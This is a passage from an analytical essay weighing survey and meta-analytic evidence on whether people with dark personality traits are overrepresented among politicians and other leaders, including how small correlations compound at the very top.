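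A gap of that size, between 0.7 and 1 standard deviations, would be important. It is about as large as the experts' ratings suggest for US presidents' callousness and narcissism. But the students had answered different questions. They completed three versions of the Dark Factor questionnaire, with 16, 35 and 70 items, while the politicians got six items that the team had chosen partly for being inoffensive. The team explains in *Appendix A* that items such as "I have lied or cheated to get my way" were too harsh to use with politicians. People agree more readily with mild statements, so the politicians' average would probably have been higher even if their personalities were the same as the students'.

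Some of the statements also mean something different to a politician. The survey started the day after each election, when candidates had just spent months trying to beat their rivals and naturally wanted them to fail.

Age can't explain the gap and may even hide part of it. The candidates were 45 on average, and dark traits tend to decline with age, so they should score lower than students. Sex explains little of the gap. Two-thirds of the candidates were men, but women in the survey scored only 0.09 points lower than comparable men, so even if every student had been a woman, sex would account for only about 0.06 points. The main remaining explanation is the wording of the questions. Settling the matter would require putting the same six statements to a representative sample of German voters, as Maier and colleagues recommend.

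Comparisons among the candidates avoid this problem because they all answered the same questions. Winners scored 0.13 points lower on dark personality than losers of similar age, sex and politics, although the researchers had expected darker candidates to win more often. The difference disappeared when the researchers also controlled for basic personality traits such as honesty and agreeableness. The first result is more useful for judging overrepresentation, though, because low honesty and low agreeableness are a large part of dark personality, and controlling for them removes much of what the comparison is meant to measure.

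This is some, but not strong, evidence against the idea that elections favour dark candidates. Of the candidates who took part, 38% ran for small parties without seats in parliament and had little chance of winning whatever their personality. The comparison also includes only people who were already on the ballot, so it wouldn't show whether parties had favoured ruthless people when choosing their candidates.

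### State legislators in the United States

An American survey, unlike the German one, had a comparison group. The political scientist Richard Hanania emailed a personality questionnaire to thousands of state legislators and compared the 278 who replied with 2,586 members of the public of similar age who had taken it online. Jarrett (2017) reports in *US politicians differed from the public* that the legislators scored higher on extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and openness to experience. The largest differences were in neuroticism and extraversion.

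The result for agreeableness counts against the view that politicians are unusually dark, because people with dark traits tend to be disagreeable. In the German survey, agreeableness correlated at -0.38 with the dark score. If legislators really are more agreeable than the public, they probably have lower levels of dark traits on average.

The finding that state legislators are calm and outgoing fits well with the evidence on presidents, whom experts rated as bolder than the public. But the experts also rated presidents as more callous than average, whereas the legislators described themselves as nicer than average. Presidents may really be less warm than state legislators, but the results also depend on whether experts rate people or people describe themselves.

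Hanania's survey measured averages on broad traits, so it can't reveal how many legislators are extreme.

### Faking and refusal

Leaders who fake their answers make their group look less dark. This affects a comparison with the public only if leaders fake more than other people do, which isn't obvious. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which politicians exaggerated their good qualities no more than citizens did. They also suggest that politicians may regard a certain ruthlessness as necessary for success and so see less reason to hide it.

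They also argue that faking can't be a severe problem in their survey, since the candidates scored higher than ordinary citizens. But that argument depends on the comparison between different questionnaires, so it doesn't add much. The candidates also had reason to be careful, because the researchers said in the consent form that they might link answers to outside records. Some candidates may also have let their staff fill in the survey.

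Faking could distort extreme scores more than it distorts averages. A highly Machiavellian politician has more to hide than a slightly vain one and is probably better at hiding it. If so, self-report surveys miss the people with the most extreme traits, who matter most here, even when the average is about right.

Babiak's method was much less vulnerable to this. He used files and other people's accounts as well as interviews, and under his agreement with the companies he could not tell anyone there exactly what he was studying. The managers therefore had little reason to prepare for a test of psychopathy, although a charming manager could still have made a good impression on him and on colleagues.

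Refusal to take part has a similar effect if darker leaders refuse more often. If 5% of the German candidates who answered were extreme, and those who didn't answer were twice as likely to be, the rate among all candidates would be 7.8%. Nobody knows whether the non-respondents were darker, but some groups responded less than others. Going by the figures in Appendix C to the German paper, about a third of sitting members of parliament responded, compared with 45% of other candidates. About 30% of candidates from the right-wing party AfD responded. Candidates further to the right reported darker personalities on average, so the missing AfD candidates probably lowered the average, though there were too few of them to change it much.

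Hanania's survey of legislators has more room for error. If he emailed at least 2,000 people, at most one in seven replied, and agreeable people may be more likely to fill in a stranger's questionnaire. That alone could make legislators look nicer than the public.

Refusals can also make an estimate too high. Babiak needed permission from companies, and most companies don't want outsiders studying their problem employees. The seven that agreed knew he was interested in dysfunctional behaviour. His figure of 3.9% is too high for companies in general if these seven let him in because they already had trouble with some managers, but too low if the companies with the worst managers kept him out.

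## Whether dark traits help people rise, and what that implies for the very top

People with dark traits could be overrepresented at the top because they want power more than others do, because they are better at getting it, or because they keep it longer. Any one of these would be enough. For instance, if narcissists are more likely to run for office, they will be overrepresented there even if voters ignore narcissism. Researchers know most about how dark traits affect getting power and least about how they affect keeping it.

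### Wanting power

In surveys, people who score high on dark traits show more interest in holding office. *The Dark is Rising* (Peterson and Palmer, 2021) summarises two earlier studies. In 2017, Blais and Pruysers found that people high in Machiavellianism and narcissism thought themselves better qualified for a political career and more likely to succeed in one. In 2019, Peterson and Palmer linked Machiavellianism to an interest in doing what a campaign requires, and found that narcissism was most consistently linked to the desire to run.

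For their newer study, they paid 804 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to answer twelve questions about the Dark Triad. They also asked participants whether they had thought about running for office and how qualified they felt. The estimated chance of having thought about running many times was about 60 percentage points higher at the highest possible dark score than at the lowest.

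An effect that large is hard to believe. Few people differ by the whole length of the scale, and the answers look odd. The three dark traits correlated with each other at 0.81 to 0.89, as if they were almost one trait. People with high dark scores reported more charitable activity, and so did people who scored high on a set of kind traits. Respondents who click "agree" on nearly everything would produce all of these results.

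Considering a run for office is also very different from running. But the three studies found effects in the same direction, and it makes sense that people who enjoy admiration and conflict would mind a campaign less than others do.

### Getting power

Psychologists use the term "leader emergence" for being chosen for a leading position or being seen as fit for one, and they distinguish it from leading well. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leader emergence, after correcting for measurement error. If both follow a bell curve, a person with above-average narcissism has about a 55% chance of being above average in leader emergence.

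Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates. Most studies of emergence put students into a discussion group with no appointed leader and had someone rate who led. That is a poor model of becoming prime minister, although it somewhat resembles a job interview or a television debate. The correlation among working adults was a little lower, at 0.12.

Narcissists' advantage seems to come from being outgoing. Extraversion correlates at 0.55 with narcissism and at 0.33 with leader emergence. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, which is enough to account for the whole 0.16 correlation between narcissism and emergence. When Grijalva and colleagues held extraversion constant, the link fell to -0.03. But in two of the three studies in an earlier paper, Brunell and colleagues' *Leader emergence* (2008), the part of narcissism that concerns power predicted emergence even with extraversion and the other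 four broad personality traits held constant.

This disagreement matters less for whether narcissists are overrepresented among leaders than for why they might be. If groups choose outgoing people, and narcissists are more often outgoing, groups will end up with more narcissistic leaders. Given the extraversion result, groups may be choosing narcissists for being outgoing, without liking anything dark about them.

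The evidence on psychopathy is similar but weaker. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathy and emerging as a leader. The correlation was largely absent in women, but the result for men is more relevant here because most of the world's top leaders are men.

Some of that weak link may again come from boldness, the disputed part of psychopathy. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms count boldness among the traits that make psychopathic leaders attractive to others. The link also seems to depend on how researchers measure emergence. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator*, a paper on dark traits, mentions a meta-analysis, apparently the same one, that linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held but not to their peers' ratings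 of them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be better at getting formal positions than at getting colleagues to see them as leaders. They may also exaggerate their careers.

Marbut, Harms and Credé published the largest review of Machiavellianism in 2025, with 163 samples and 510,925 people. It covered 15 outcomes, so only part of the data concerns who becomes a leader. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the findings on whether Machiavellians attain leadership were inconsistent. Marbut told Dolan that they are "no less likely than anyone else" to be placed in leadership roles. A survey by Andrea Máté of the University of Debrecen found higher Machiavellianism among middle and top managers than among people who managed nobody, but a single survey of people already in their jobs is weaker evidence than the review.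 None of these meta-analyses covers sadism.

### Students followed for fourteen years

Most of the studies in these reviews measured personality and leadership at about the same time or followed groups of students for a few weeks. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) instead used personality questionnaires that students at American universities had filled in as part of their coursework, before their careers began. About 14 years later, the researchers asked them how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in the hierarchy. The paper's first study had 457 participants. The second had 214 and also collected ratings from 540 of their coworkers.

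Extraverted students had more power later on (coefficients of 0.25 and 0.24), but disagreeable students had neither more nor less (0.045 and 0.02). The second study suggests that this is because two effects roughly cancelled out. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with more power, but they were also less helpful and generous, which was associated with less power.

Disagreeableness includes callousness, deceit and selfishness, so although it isn't the same as the Dark Tetrad, this is evidence against a large advantage. It is much weaker evidence against a small one. Combining the two studies gives a coefficient of about 0.04, with a 95% interval from roughly -0.04 to 0.11. A weak positive correlation like the one Landay and colleagues found is within that range. Detecting a correlation of 0.07 reliably would take about 1,600 people, more than twice as many as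 the two studies had together.

Anderson and colleagues write that nasty people "reach the top just as often as nice individuals". Their participants were about 38 years old on average, and the study measured their standing within their own workplace, so few of them can have been at the top of anything large. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that Anderson said the findings aren't directly about electoral politics, but that he expected some parallels because politicians also need allies and disagreeable ones may have trouble keeping them.

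### Keeping power

Narcissists may lose some of their appeal as people get to know them. In the samples that Grijalva and colleagues pooled, the correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer. The intervals overlapped, so the drop may be due to chance, but it fits a 1998 study by Delroy Paulhus that they describe. In his discussion groups, which met for several weeks, members at first called the narcissists confident and entertaining, but by the end called them hostile, arrogant and cold.

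Machiavellians don't seem to suffer the same decline. Marbut told Dolan that their reputations stay stable over time, and the review found that those with long tenure tended to be seen as more ethical. This may be because they had reshaped their organisations' norms, or because the disliked ones had already left.

The best study of people who already hold high office is *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016), in which Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues judged the character of 151 US senators from their nonverbal behaviour in speeches. According to Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate*, assistants watched 502 video clips from 1989 to 1998, one for each senator in each Congress, looking for signs of virtues such as humility and vices such as a lack of empathy. Senators who seemed virtuous gained influence after taking on leadership roles, while those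 who showed signs of vice, particularly psychopathy, gained none or lost some.

This is some evidence that dark traits don't help people use power, but a senator's manner in a televised speech is a rough guide to character. The study also can't show whether callous people are more likely to reach the Senate, because all 151 senators had already won a seat. And it measured influence rather than how long senators stayed in office.

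How long people stay in power could greatly affect how common dark traits are among rulers. Suppose 5% of the people who take power in a group of countries have extreme dark traits, and that they last 20 years while the others last ten. Then at any given time about 9.5% of the rulers have those traits. A dictator can prolong his stay more easily than a senator can, because he can jail people who want him gone.

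### From a small correlation to the very top

A correlation of 0.07 between a dark trait and power matters little in an ordinary workplace, but it matters more among the most powerful people. Suppose that power and the trait together follow a bell curve, and that 2% of the population are above the cutoff for the trait, which is 2.05 standard deviations above the average. The most powerful one in a million people (about 8,000 worldwide) are on average nearly five standard deviations above the mean in power. Their average on the trait is 0.07 times that, or about 0.35 standard deviations above the population average. That puts the cutoff about 1.7 standard deviations above their own average, so 4.4% of them are above it, compared with 2% of the population.

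| Correlation between trait and power | Share above the cutoff in the most powerful 1% | Share in the most powerful one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| -0.07 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.07 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 0.15 | 4.7% | 9% |

The ratio is larger for rarer trait levels. If only one person in 1,000 reaches a given level, a correlation of 0.15 makes that level about nine times as common among the most powerful one in a million as in the general population, and a correlation of 0.07 makes it three times as common. The great majority of very powerful people would still be below the cutoff in every case.

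The table also shows that a small change in the correlation can reverse the estimate. Moving it from 0.07 to -0.07 turns a doubling into underrepresentation, and the data from Anderson and colleagues don't rule out a slightly negative correlation.

The biographers' ratings of US presidents fit the higher figure better. If presidents are among the most powerful one in a million people, the gap of 0.74 standard deviations between them and the public on the cold part of psychopathy implies a correlation of up to 0.15 between that trait and power. The true correlation may well be lower, given the doubts about comparing the biographers' ratings with the public's.

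All of this assumes that a correlation found among students and office workers holds unchanged for people who are far more powerful. No sample of heads of state exists to test that assumption, and the relationship could be curved rather than linear. Landay and colleagues found small but consistent curves in the relationship between psychopathy and every leadership outcome they studied, and Grijalva and colleagues found that managers with moderate narcissism got the best ratings from their supervisors. With curves like these, people with extreme traits could remain rare at the top.

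A little evidence supports a related assumption, that leaders' scores vary as much as everyone else's. Grijalva and colleagues compared the variance of narcissism scores in studies of leaders with the variance in the test's manual, and the ratio was 0.97. Companies had apparently not filtered out people with extreme scores. But these leaders were ordinary managers, and a head of government has gone through many more rounds of selection.

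Those rounds can multiply a small bias in either direction. If people with extreme traits are 20% more likely than others to pass each of six rounds, they end up three times as common at the top as at the bottom. If they are 10% less likely to pass each round, they end up about half as common. A political career may well include rounds of both kinds. Ruthlessness could help someone take over a local party but then put off voters. There is a hint of the second effect in Germany, where winning candidates scored slightly lower on dark traits.

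### Coups, purges and revolutions

Some routes to power may select for ruthlessness much more strongly than elections do. A politician who loses an election is usually in no physical danger, but a plotter who fails in a coup may be shot, and one who succeeds may have to kill people. Those who are frightened of dying or sickened by killing will mostly stay out of coups. Purges select for ruthlessness again, because in a regime where rivals kill each other, those who strike first at old friends are more likely to survive.

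The political scientist Jeff Colgan made part of this argument in *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013). Revolutions are dangerous and usually fail, so the people who lead them tend to be unusually tolerant of risk and ambitious to change things. Colgan found that leaders who came to power through revolution were more likely than others to start international conflicts.

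That supports selection for risk-taking, but risk-taking is closer to boldness than to cruelty, and plenty of brave people have joined revolutions out of conviction. Revolutionary governments also face frightened neighbours and foreign enemies, which could lead to wars whatever the leader is like. Plotters also need each other, so a man nobody trusts will find it hard to organise a coup. This is Anderson's point about allies with higher stakes.

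The expert ratings of autocrats can't settle this, since all 14 autocrats in that study came to power through elections. A better test would compare rulers who seized power with rulers who inherited it. If the selection argument is right, heirs should have roughly ordinary levels of dark traits, because they don't have to want the throne or fight for it, and usurpers should have higher levels. Raters would have to judge both groups only on what they did before they ruled, which is difficult, as historians found when they tried to describe Hitler as he was before 1933.

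I suspect the argument is right about civil wars and violent purges, where selection is so harsh that it is hard to see how it could leave the mix of traits unchanged. But the argument rests more on reasoning about incentives than on personality measurements.

### Does power change people?

People could also become darker after they gain power. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested this with real money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders and let them decide how to pay themselves and their followers. Some options gave the leader more but left the group with less overall. Leaders took more for themselves when they were given more followers and more options. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

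Because the researchers decided how much power each person got, selection can't explain the result. But the experiment only shows a change in behaviour during a game, and someone who takes more when they have more opportunities and nobody can stop them may have the same character as before. It doesn't show whether years as president would make a normal person callous.

Different kinds of power also seem to have different effects. In *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (2018), Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues separated power over other people from control over one's own life, since a high position usually brings both. Power over others was associated with more aggression and exploitation, while personal control was associated with less aggression. If so, the worst position would combine great power over others with very little security, which describes many dictators fairly well.

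Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable students didn't gain more power, so they suggest that having power may be why so many powerful people behave badly. Their data offer little support for this, because disagreeableness was also unrelated to power when they measured personality again at the end of the study. If power had made people noticeably more disagreeable, those who had gained the most should have scored higher by then. Either ordinary workplace power is too weak to have this effect, or it changes how people act without changing how they describe themselves.

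Researchers could separate the traits people bring to office from the effects of holding it by testing every candidate well before an election and again some years later, then comparing narrow winners with narrow losers. Luck decides many close races, so these two groups should start out much alike. If their scores later diverge, office is changing the winners. If candidates already score higher than similar people who never ran, dark traits are drawing people into politics. If clear winners scored higher than clear losers before the election, elections are favouring people with those traits.

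Even a large study of this kind would contain few future heads of government. To include enough of them, researchers would need old test results for whole generations, such as those from countries that have given personality tests to military conscripts, and would have to wait to see who rose. The tests would also have to measure something close to callousness. The records would cover mostly men, and because they would come mostly from peaceful democracies, they would provide little evidence about who wins civil wars.
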